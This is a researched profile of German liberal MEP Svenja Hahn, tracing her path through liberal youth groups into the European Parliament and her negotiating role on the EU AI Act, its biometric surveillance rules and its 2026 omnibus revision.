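# Svenja Hahn: a German liberal's career and work on European digital law

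## From Hamburg to the European Parliament

Svenja Hahn (born in Hamburg on 25 July 1989) is a German politician who has represented the Free Democratic Party (FDP), Germany's liberal, pro-business party, in the European Parliament since 2019. Most of her legislative work concerns digital markets and technology, and she negotiated the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) for the Parliament's liberal group. She has also been president of the ALDE Party, a Europe-wide association of liberal parties, since 2024 and a deputy leader of the FDP since 2025.

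She grew up in Schleswig-Holstein, the state between Hamburg and the Danish border. She studied history and cultural studies at the University of Giessen and then media studies at Humboldt University in Berlin, on a scholarship from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the FDP. From 2015 to 2019 she worked in public relations in Hamburg for edding, a maker of marker pens. *Svenja Hahn*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, mentions other jobs in communications and journalism but doesn't give the employers or years. She had no background in law or engineering when she began to work on technical legislation.

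### Student politics and the liberal youth organisations

Hahn dates her start in politics to 2009, during her bachelor's degree. In June of that year, students across Germany went on strike over what they saw as an underfunded and unfair education system. ALDE Party's *Svenja Hahn* (2024), an interview for the party's bulletin, reports more than 100,000 protesters in over 70 cities, some of whom blocked entrances and occupied offices. The interviewer counts Hahn among the strikers, though she sounds more like a critic in her own account. She recalled thinking that keeping people out of a university does not improve anyone's education, and that if she disliked the method, she ought to go where she could make a difference.

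Hahn ran for the student parliament with the Liberal University Groups (Liberale Hochschulgruppen), enjoyed it, and went on to join both the FDP and its youth wing, the Young Liberals (Junge Liberale). She described this in the youth wing's magazine, *jung+liberal* (2019). She wrote in a short autobiography for the ALDE Party that she first voted for the FDP in the European election of June 2009. She has not given the exact year she joined the FDP.

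Hahn came to European Liberal Youth (LYMEC), the youth organisation of the ALDE Party, through her international work for the Young Liberals. Her first LYMEC event was a training course in Brussels in 2012 with about 30 other young people, and she has said she left it with her head spinning, feeling she had found her political world. *Interview of MEP Svenja Hahn* (Rambaud and Bareth, 2019) gives 2014 as the year she joined LYMEC, but that was the year she entered its board. *Svenja Hahn*, a speaker's biography from CECE, the European association of construction equipment makers, lists her as press officer from 2014 to 2016, vice-president from 2016 to 2018 and president from 2018 to 2020. The work was unpaid, and for most of that time she did it alongside her job at edding. By early 2019 she had visited 32 European countries in five years.

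Her record in the Hamburg FDP is much harder to trace. Neither CECE nor Bruegel names any office she held there, nor does *Svenja Hahn MEP*, a profile by the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), a network of legislators. The state party's own papers show her only as a member of the European Parliament. She gave a speech titled "A Europe that acts" at its conference on 7 November 2021, according to its activity report (FDP Hamburg, 2023). The executive committee's rules make the city's MEP a standing guest at meetings rather than a voting member (FDP Hamburg, 2025). She may well have held earlier posts in the city, but the available evidence suggests that she rose more through the youth organisations than through the state party.

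### How an FDP candidate wins a seat

Germany elects its 96 members of the European Parliament by proportional representation. Each voter casts one vote for a list, and there are no constituencies (Bundeswahlleiter, 2019). A party may run one list for the whole country or separate lists for the states. The FDP runs a single nationwide list, and voters cannot change the order of the names on it. A candidate from Hamburg therefore needs the backing of the Hamburg party, then a high place on the list from the federal party's delegates, and finally enough votes for the list nationwide.

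The Young Liberals made Hahn their lead candidate for the 2019 European election. At the FDP's congress in Berlin on 27 January 2019, she competed for second place on the party's list of 177 names and won it with 72.73%, according to the FDP's *Bundesliste der Freien Demokraten zur Europawahl 2019* (2019). Nicola Beer took first place with 85.98%, and the candidates in places three to five received between 89% and 93%. Hahn was the only one of the top five who faced an opponent, so her percentage is not directly comparable with theirs.

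Her youth organisation remained her main base in the campaign. She planned a tour of its state branches for April 2019, and at its federal congress in Bremen that month, delegates devoted the Sunday to the European election and her speech. *Junge Liberale bestätigen Ria Schröder als Bundesvorsitzende* (2019), an FDP news item on the congress, includes a message from Christian Lindner, then the party's leader, calling for a strong joint campaign to send her to the Parliament.

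On 26 May 2019 the FDP received 2,028,594 votes, or 5.4%, and won five seats, up from three in 2014, according to the Bundeswahlleiter. There has been no minimum share of the vote since 2014. Under the Sainte-Laguë/Schepers method, officials divide every list's votes by the same number, round each result to the nearest whole seat, and adjust the number until the seats add up to 96. For 2019 a divisor of 374,000 reproduces the official distribution and gives the FDP 5.42, which rounds to five seats. Hahn, second on the list, needed a result of only 1.5, or about 561,000 votes, roughly 1.5% of the total. The party could have lost most of its voters and still have sent her to Brussels, so the January vote in Berlin mattered much more to her than the one in May. She was 29, while the average age of the newly elected German members was 48.8.

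Hahn took a similar route five years later. The Hamburg FDP nominated her unanimously in 2023, according to a party spokesperson cited in Aussiedlerbote's *European elections*, a news report. She said she wanted to continue her work on free trade and artificial intelligence. The nomination was for a place on the FDP's nationwide list. *Die Wahlbewerberinnen und Wahlbewerber aus der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2024), published by the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin), shows that all 194 of the party's candidates stood on that list. The news report's description of the vote as one for first place on a Hamburg state list is therefore misleading. Hahn again received second place, this time behind Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, a member of the German parliament from Düsseldorf. The next candidate living in Hamburg was in place 77.

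The FDP won 2,061,334 votes in June 2024, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Arbeitstabellen für die Europawahl 2024*. That was nearly 33,000 more than in 2019, but more people voted and the party's share slipped to 5.2%. It kept its five seats, a figure shown in *Ergebnisse der Europawahl 2024 in ganz Europa* (2024), a chart by the German medical technology association BVMed based on the returning officer's data.

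Aussiedlerbote also calls Hahn the first liberal ever to represent Hamburg in the European Parliament, but later in the same report it makes the narrower claim that she is the first liberal woman from the city to do so. The claims may be true, but the report offers no evidence for either, and neither has been independently confirmed. German members have no city constituencies, so checking would mean going through earlier liberal members by place of residence. The check would also have to cover the years before the first direct elections in 1979, when national parliaments sent the members, because Hahn could be the first liberal elected from Hamburg without being the first to represent it.

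### Groups, rapporteurs and committee posts

Members of the Parliament sit in political groups, which are alliances of like-minded parties from different countries, and national delegations work within these groups. In 2019 a group needed at least 25 members from at least a quarter of the member states. The five FDP members joined Renew Europe, the liberal and centrist group, which had 108 of the 751 seats when the new Parliament first met. Renew Europe, a group of legislators, overlaps in membership with the ALDE Party, which is a separate association of parties.

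A law usually starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament sends it to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Each of the other political groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate the proposal on its behalf. A group's coordinator leads its members on the committee and helps decide who gets which proposal. The Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, each settle on a position. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to agree on the final text.

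These roles matter for judging any member's record. A shadow rapporteur from a mid-sized group can strongly influence a law, because the rapporteur needs votes and only a handful of people negotiate over them. A member without a role on the file can usually do little more than propose amendments and vote.

Hahn has been a member of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) since 2019. The committee deals with rules for products, consumers and much of the digital economy. Before the election, she had named the digital single market as the subject she would most like to work on. In her November 2019 interview with Rambaud and Bareth, she listed digitalisation among the biggest challenges facing the EU. She wanted to turn it "from a buzzword into action" and said that the open question was who would set the standards for artificial intelligence, which she thought had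 to rest on European values. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until 2021. She also called it a strategic mistake for Germany to let the Chinese company Huawei install 5G mobile infrastructure.

Hahn became Renew Europe's coordinator in IMCO in 2024, according to IPAC. The role gave her a say in who handles each proposal that reaches the committee, and she also negotiates some proposals herself.

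Her second field is trade. She began as a substitute on the Committee on International Trade (INTA), where she concentrated on South and Southeast Asia, responsible business conduct and the circular economy. She became a full member in her second term, and Renew Europe's *HAHN Svenja* lists her as one. WEXFO's *Svenja Hahn*, a biography from a Norwegian conference on free expression, describes her as the FDP's trade spokesperson in the Parliament and says she wanted trade agreements with New Zealand, Australia, India and the South American bloc Mercosur. She is also a member of the Parliament's delegation for relations with Southeast Asia and a substitute on its China delegation.

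Between September 2020 and March 2022 she was also Renew Europe's coordinator on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which studied AI and made recommendations but could not amend laws. She was already in this post when the Commission's proposal arrived, and for about a year afterwards she worked on both the committee and the proposal. In the autumn of 2021 she was also one of the FDP's negotiators on home affairs, civil rights and consumer protection in the coalition talks with the Social Democrats and the Greens.

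### What she worked on in her first term

One rough guide to where a member's time goes is the number of amendments that carry her name. For Hahn's first term the largest counts, and one smaller one that bears on her views, are these:

| Proposal | What it regulates | Amendments signed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI systems, with duties that depend on their risk | 365 |
| Corporate due diligence | Large companies' duty to look for human rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains | 281 |
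| Digital Services Act | How online platforms deal with illegal content and with their users | 237 |
| Digital Markets Act | How the largest platforms treat competitors and business customers | 76 |
| Child sexual abuse online | Detection and removal of abuse material by online services | 37 |

That makes 996 signatures on five proposals. Surprisingly, the corporate due diligence proposal, which concerns supply chains, has more signatures than either of the big platform laws, though this fits her work on responsible business conduct in INTA.

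These counts are a poor measure of influence. Hahn signed nearly all of these amendments with colleagues, and a joint amendment counts once for every signatory, whoever wrote it. Totals also rise when a law is longer or when members split one idea into a separate amendment for each paragraph it touches. Many amendments never come to a vote. In the draft voting list on the AI Act from the European Parliament (2023), for example, amendment 796 carries the names of Hahn and six others, three of them from the FDP's 2019 list, and a note says that it falls if the committee adopts compromise amendment 6. Compromise amendments are texts that rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs agree before the vote, often by merging parts of what individual members proposed. A negotiator's count is therefore the same whether she gets what she wanted through a compromise text without her name on it or gets nothing.

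The wording of an amendment is better evidence than the total, because it commits its signatories to a specific position. The clearest example from her first term concerns private messages. In 2022 the Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order online services, including messaging services, to search for child sexual abuse material. Supporters argued that abusers use private channels to avoid detection. Opponents replied that a provider cannot search end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, without weakening the protection for everyone.

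Hahn took the opponents' side. *37 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2022/0155(COD)*, compiled by Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work, includes a proposed new article on encryption and a "Prohibition on General Monitoring". It describes end-to-end encryption as essential for the security and confidentiality of users' communications, "including those of children". This makes child protection an argument for encryption, since weakening it would expose children's private messages along with everyone else's. A proposed recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but is not binding, goes further and calls for protecting private content against "any kind of general or targeted surveillance". Taken literally, that would rule out searches aimed at a single suspect as well as the mass scanning of messages. However, the article's title mentions only general monitoring,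 and it is not obvious that the signatories meant to go beyond that.

Hahn already disliked automatic screening in early 2019, nearly two years before the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act. At the time, she told Junge Liberale that she would like to reopen the EU's copyright reform, which she thought lawmakers had botched with upload filters (software that checks posts before they appear) and a special right for press publishers. In her view, they were trying to force old business models into a new world.

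## Negotiating the AI Act, 2020 to 2024

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it) and the mass scraping of photos to build facial recognition databases. Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which include AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Their makers must manage risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Article 50 sets transparency duties, for example that people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose AI. Most other software, such as a spam filter, has almost no duties under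 the Act. The article numbers refer to the 2024 text, parts of which the EU amended in 2026.

### From AIDA to the negotiations

Before working on the AI Act, Hahn was Renew Europe's coordinator on the AIDA committee. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the same group, chaired the committee, according to European Interest. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted its final report, which the committee adopted on 22 March 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. In it, the committee advised regulators to counter fears about AI by pointing to its uses in healthcare, climate policy and the economy.

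In an interview with Reuters, summarised in PYMNTS's *EU Lawmaker*, Hahn called for "a general positive approach towards artificial intelligence". She also said that the Commission's definition of AI and its types of risk needed more work, and that data protection rules should stay out of the AI Act.

The Parliament gave the proposal jointly to IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was co-rapporteur for IMCO, and Tudorache was co-rapporteur for LIBE. Hahn was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, and Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, negotiated for the group in the Legal Affairs Committee. Renew Europe therefore had at least three people working on the Act, of whom Tudorache had the most powerful position.

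In April 2022, more than a year before the Parliament voted, Hahn set out her aims in *The Parliamentary View*, an interview published by eco, the German internet industry's association. She said AI seems abstract to many people although they already use it, and gave music recommendations and vaccine development as examples. She wanted to stop applications that endanger human rights and democracy, such as biometric monitoring in public spaces. For other applications, she wanted narrow framework laws with little bureaucracy for start-ups and small firms. She called over-regulating harmless applications "the biggest killer of innovation". She criticised conservatives for "surveillance fantasies" and the left for trying to regulate AI down to the smallest detail. She also complained that several political camps kept adding matters that other laws already covered.

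### Biometric surveillance in public spaces

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Police can do this live, as people walk past, or later with recordings. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned only live use by police in public spaces, with exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims and suspects of serious crimes. Chander (2021), writing for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), thought the exceptions left "ample room" for surveillance. Benifei saw two more gaps, since the ban covered neither searches of recordings nor private spaces.

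Hahn was already calling for biometric surveillance to be ruled out in a Reuters interview in March 2022, although the headline of Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker highlights law enforcement benefits of AI applications, face biometrics* suggests the opposite. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* describes a meeting with campaigners where she explained her reasons. Breyer, an MEP for the German Pirate Party, moderated the event. Hahn said that China, Iran and Russia used AI for repression, and that European governments wanted the same tools for what they considered good causes. She thought the line between the two was very thin, since some EU governments were already working against democratic principles.

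Hahn didn't expect to win easily. She told the campaigners that the member states wanted these tools, and advised them to put pressure on their governments at home. She said that only Germany opposed the technology in the Council at that point, because its coalition agreement, which she had helped to negotiate, required it to.

Her own group took time to reach the same position. Tudorache argued in early 2022 that police had legitimate uses for facial recognition. By September he had changed his mind and said that most of Renew Europe now supported a ban, because exemptions for the police would be very hard to control. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reports that the Greens and the Social Democrats had backed a ban before Renew Europe.

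The Parliament's text of June 2023 included nearly everything Hahn wanted. It banned all live identification in public spaces and most searches of recordings, as EDRi noted in a statement carried by EUbusiness. Police could still search recordings in connection with serious crimes if a court approved.

The final law is much weaker, and she fell furthest short of her demand here. Article 5 bans live identification by police but lets member states allow it for three purposes: finding victims of certain crimes and missing people, preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and locating suspects of listed serious offences. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, but in urgent cases the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Like the proposal, the article doesn't cover private spaces.

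The Act does not ban searches of recordings, so both gaps Benifei had named remained. Article 26(10) treats these searches as a high-risk use and requires approval within 48 hours. The police do not need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on "objective and verifiable facts" linked to the offence. They may not search recordings in an untargeted way without any connection to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person.

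Hahn accused the Council of changing this part after the political agreement of 8 December 2023. The Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, circulated a full legal text on 22 December. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that she found it "unspeakable" that the text departed from the agreement on crucial points. According to Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, she called the change an "attack on civil rights" that could allow uses otherwise known only from authoritarian states.

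The available evidence supports Hahn's main point. According to Bodoky (2024), in *EU*, an article for the Swiss retailer Galaxus, the terms reached in December allowed searches of recordings for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, while the later draft had no list of offences. The final article has none either. Hahn also complained that nobody had defined when a search counts as retrospective, so police might avoid the rules on live use by waiting a few minutes. Article 3 partly addresses this by including "limited short delays" in live identification, but it doesn't say how many minutes that allows. Her warning that police could use the technology for minor administrative offences seems overstated, since Article 26(10) refers to criminal offences, though these include petty crimes.

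### General-purpose AI

The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI. It assigned duties according to a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, the member states agreed on a draft that would have extended high-risk duties to general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses. The Commission was to work out the details later.

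In a statement published by ALDE Party (2023), Hahn called for "quality standards instead of bans or blanket high-risk classifications", consistent with what she had told eco a year earlier. If most uses of a model are harmless, labelling only the dangerous uses high-risk avoids the burden that a label on the whole model would place on the rest.

The Parliament's text followed this approach but went further than "quality standards" suggests, proposing legal duties backed by penalties. Developers of foundation models, its term for large models that others can build on, would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, check their data and register their models. Developers of generative AI would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

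The final law still treats general-purpose models separately. Under Article 53, their developers must document them, give technical information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The law does not class a general-purpose model as high-risk just because someone could misuse it, so Hahn got most of what she wanted on this issue.

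She defended the result mainly as help for small firms. Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a press release from the night of the December agreement, quotes her saying that European companies integrating systems such as ChatGPT would be spared unnecessary burdens. Her argument has some merit, because a small firm can't inspect a model it only rents, so it depends on the developer for information.

The dangers of AI that Hahn named in these years concerned civil rights and democracy. She is not known to have commented on severe or catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

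### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company can develop and test an AI system with guidance from the authorities before selling it. The 2021 proposal allowed but did not require member states to set up sandboxes. Hahn called it a priority to "significantly strengthen experimentation" in them. The Parliament's 2023 text required every member state to have at least one.

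Article 57 of the final law contains the same requirement, with a deadline of August 2026 in the 2024 text. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith don't face fines under the Act, but they remain liable for damage to others. Article 58 generally makes access free for small firms and start-ups.

Hahn achieved this demand more fully than her other two, but it was also the least contested. Agence Europe reports that when MEPs discussed sandboxes in committee in 2022, most of those who raised the subject stressed how useful they could be, and Voss was among the supporters. Because the measure had so many backers, it is hard to know how much difference Hahn made.

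### The case for stricter rules

Greens, Social Democrats and digital rights groups argued that facial recognition would be harmful even if it made no mistakes. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, said at the meeting with campaigners that even a system without errors would be unacceptable. Breyer argued that people who constantly feel watched can't stand up freely for their rights, and if that is right, more accurate technology makes the problem worse.

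Their objections to the final text were more concrete. Patrick Breyer warned in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that cities could use recordings to drive out homeless people for trespassing, which he said had happened in Como, or to identify demonstrators. He added that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, enough to justify permanent live surveillance of any public space. That conclusion is doubtful because Article 5 requires approval for each use and limits on time and place, though these limits could have little effect if a court is lenient. Reclaim Your Face objected in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the EU was for the first time setting conditions for practices it should have banned. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024), of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch,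 called the restrictions on facial recognition minimal.

Hahn agreed with most of this. She disagreed with the left about the rest of the Act, where she thought extra duties would burden harmless products and repeat existing law. She wanted strict limits on the state but light ones on companies. The argument about repetition is weaker where people can't enforce an existing right because they don't know how a system reached its decision. Article 86 now gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions. In *AI Act*, Melchior presents such rights as a key part of the law, so liberals didn't all agree on which rules the Act needed.

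### The case for police powers and lighter duties

Governments that wanted wider police powers cited particular emergencies. Their 2022 drafts added threats to critical infrastructure to a list that already included kidnappings. France went further in a November 2023 document, quoted in Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. It wanted police to be able to use signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The argument for wider powers is easiest to accept when a child has been kidnapped, because a match within minutes could save a life.

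Hahn answered that bad governments can also use powers granted for good reasons. This is a serious argument about institutions, and the state of democracy in some member states strengthened it. But it doesn't settle what the police should do about the child, and her public statements from these years don't really deal with that case. Supporters of the exceptions could reply that courts and short time limits exist to separate such cases from abuse by bad governments. Her dispute with the Council over recordings suggests why she didn't trust such safeguards to survive.

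Industry had the opposite complaint. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, said a day after the December agreement that the rules on generative AI went too far and would burden companies. Hahn had just called the same rules innovation-friendly. By March 2024 she had moved somewhat closer to Bitkom's view, saying that she had wanted "an even more innovation-friendly regulation", but she still thought it mattered that developers had a legal framework.

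### Her statements and her vote

On 11 May 2023 Hahn voted in the joint committee for the Parliament's position, which passed by 83 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023). She said the text bore "a clear liberal handwriting" and defied both conservative wishes for surveillance and "left-wing fantasies of over-regulation". She made similar comments when the full Parliament adopted its position in June.

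In her quoted statement on the December agreement, Hahn praised the rules on general-purpose AI and didn't mention facial recognition. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that by 12 January 2024, with the full legal text available, the FDP's members in the Parliament rejected the compromise. But the party was also in government in Berlin, and Ersen, Rinke and Chambers reported for Reuters that month that it had dropped its objections and Germany would approve the Act.

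The Parliament adopted the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) shows that Hahn and the other four FDP members abstained, and it lists no later correction to her vote. Of the 89 Renew Europe members who voted, 80 voted in favour and only seven abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

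Renew Europe's press release that day, *AI Act*, doesn't mention Hahn's abstention or facial recognition. It quotes her on "important successes", including the sandboxes, the risk classification and a definition of AI in line with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. She had told Reuters two years earlier that the definition and the risk types needed work, so these were gains for her. Her objections in January are the most likely reason she abstained, though her wish for lighter rules may have contributed.

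### How liberal was the text?

Her claim about liberal handwriting comes from party press releases and concerns the Parliament's position of 2023, before the Council weakened the part she cared about most. It is partly right about her group, because one of the two co-rapporteurs was a liberal. But the other was a Social Democrat, and Renew Europe cast only 14 of the 83 committee votes in favour, compared with 26 from the conservative European People's Party and 23 from the Social Democrats. Tudorache himself said that all major groups supported the text, and Benifei called it "a collective effort" before the June vote, as the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023) records.

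Other groups also claimed credit. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) credited the Greens with the safeguards on fundamental rights and the environment. After the final vote, the Social Democrats presented their own members as the main reason for the Act's success, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024).

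Hahn called the biometric ban "a liberal win", but the Greens and the Social Democrats supported it first, so it is a poor example of liberal influence. It is better evidence of her own judgement, because she opposed biometric surveillance while Tudorache was still defending police use. Her group later adopted her position, though no available source shows that she persuaded it. The treatment of general-purpose AI fits her claim of liberal influence better because it closely matches her stated position, but the only evidence that liberal pressure produced it is her own word.

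## Product rules and the 2026 revision of the AI Act

While negotiating the AI Act, Hahn also worked on two lesser-known laws about standards and machinery. They are relevant because the Act borrows its method from EU product law, and because much of the argument over its 2026 revision was about how far it should apply to products that already have their own safety rules.

### How EU product law works

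EU product laws usually set a goal and leave the technical detail to standards. For example, a law may require that a machine can't injure its operator, without specifying how far the blade must be from the operator's hand. The Commission then asks one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a harmonised standard. These bodies are private associations, and experts from companies do much of the drafting. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can use another method but then has to show that it satisfies the law.

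Manufacturers check most products themselves. For some riskier products they must hire a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a government has approved for the job.

The AI Act uses the same system for high-risk AI. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, so the people who write the standards largely decide what a developer has to measure. A law that relies on this system is also hard to follow when its standards are late, as the AI Act's were.

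### Standards bodies and machinery

Hahn was the Parliament's rapporteur on Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which amended the rules for the standards bodies in 2022. The Commission worried that companies from outside Europe had too much say over standards with legal effect in the EU, especially at ETSI, where companies are members and can vote. Under the amendment, only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests, such as whether to accept the request and whether to adopt the resulting standard. Companies can still contribute to the technical work. The change fits Hahn's view in 2019 that AI standards should rest on European values, and her criticism of Huawei's role in 5G. It is less clear which parts of the final text came from her.

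She was also Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur on the machinery regulation, which the Commission proposed on the same day as the AI Act. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and will apply from January 2027. MEPs replaced the Commission's term "high-risk machinery products" with a longer phrase about machines that need a specific assessment procedure, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI driven machines*. An unnamed source told the agency that AI was not dangerous in itself but could be harmful in some situations. MEPs still wanted stricter checks for machinery that uses AI, and the final regulation requires a notified body to assess certain safety components based on machine learning. The source's reasoning resembles what Hahn was saying about the AI Act at the time, but nothing links her personally to the change of wording.

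The two laws therefore overlapped from the start, since a machine with an AI safety component could fall under both.

### The AI omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties had taken effect. The standards were late, and many governments had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act. The Commission wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or by a fixed deadline at the latest. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that the changes would save companies and authorities up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of it from dropping the duty to train staff in AI. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical.

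The Parliament again gave the proposal to two committees. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, was rapporteur for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew Europe, was rapporteur for the civil liberties committee. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* reports that Hahn was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur in IMCO. As in the first negotiation, a liberal colleague of hers held one of the two most powerful positions.

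Hahn published her amendments before the Parliament released the full set, as did Kokalari and Axel Voss, the conservatives' shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee. Caroli, in *The Pandora box is officially open*, calls them very important players. By March the negotiators had agreed on fixed dates instead of the Commission's flexible ones. They had also added two measures the Commission had not proposed: a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and lighter rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

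IMCO and the civil liberties committee adopted this position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. These majorities don't show how much support each change had, because members voted on the delay, the ban and the product rules together.

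The product rules were the hardest part of the trilogue. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, on top of the product law. For those under Section B, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to write matching AI requirements into the product law. The Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B, a plan known as the Annex I merger. Hahn and Voss defended it in a joint article on 22 April. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz also told German business leaders in April that he would push to exempt industrial AI where possible.

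The negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May, a week after an earlier attempt had failed to produce one. It moved machinery to Section B and left the other laws where they were. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, as the law firm Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026) records. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. The main changes are these:

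| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | AI Act duties apply directly | Requirements move to the machinery regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
| Nudifier apps and AI-generated child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
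| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |

Before the deal, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026 and to AI built into products in August 2027. The deal delayed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by one year for AI built into products. Summaries of the deal often give August 2026 as the old date for both.

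Besides apps made for the purpose, the ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Renew Europe's press release on the deal, *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to “nudifiers”* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026), credits the group with tabling the ban. But the Council put a similar ban in its own position, and Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* describes the MEPs as following the Council's example.

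In the same press release, Hahn called the deal a step in the right direction because it limited "unnecessary double regulation of industrial AI" and took machinery out of the Act. She did not mention the ban, which McNamara welcomed, or the new dates. McNamara's words and the group's claim of credit are therefore not evidence that Hahn had a part in either.

### A factory robot under the old and new rules

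A company might build a robot arm that packs boxes next to workers, with a camera system trained by machine learning that stops the arm when someone comes too close. The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside check under its own safety law. The camera system is a safety component because it is meant to prevent injuries. If it is also one of the machine-learning components for which the machinery regulation requires a check by a notified body, it would count as high-risk.

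Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer would have had to follow two laws from August 2027. The machinery regulation would have covered the robot as a whole, including whether the arm stops in time. The AI Act would have covered the camera system, including whether its training data showed enough workers of different heights in different clothing, whether it kept records, and whether a person could override it. The manufacturer would not necessarily have needed two complete rounds of testing, because the Act already let manufacturers build its requirements into their existing risk and quality procedures, as the European Union notes in the introduction to the 2026 regulation.

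Under the new text, the manufacturer follows the machinery regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation by delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. The requirements must reflect those in the AI Act, including the duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until these requirements and their standards are ready, the manufacturer still has to assess the robot's risks using the current state of technology. It may also use standards written for the AI Act.

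If the Commission does this on time and copies the requirements faithfully, the camera system will have much the same duties as before, but a year later and in a single law. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that the change leaves machinery in a "two-year limbo", and that standards can't provide protection that the law doesn't guarantee. The second point is right, but the move to Section B isn't the main cause of the wait, because AI in lifts and toys stayed in Section A and its duties don't start until August 2028 either. The greater risk for the robot's users is that the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules.

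The omnibus also changed what counts as a safety component. Suppose the robot has a second AI system that plans the arm's movements to save time. According to the regulation's introduction, a system meant only to improve performance has no safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, and a planning error could swing the arm into a worker. The second system might therefore count as a safety component, so the manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the introduction alone.

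### Relief for industry and the fear of weaker protection

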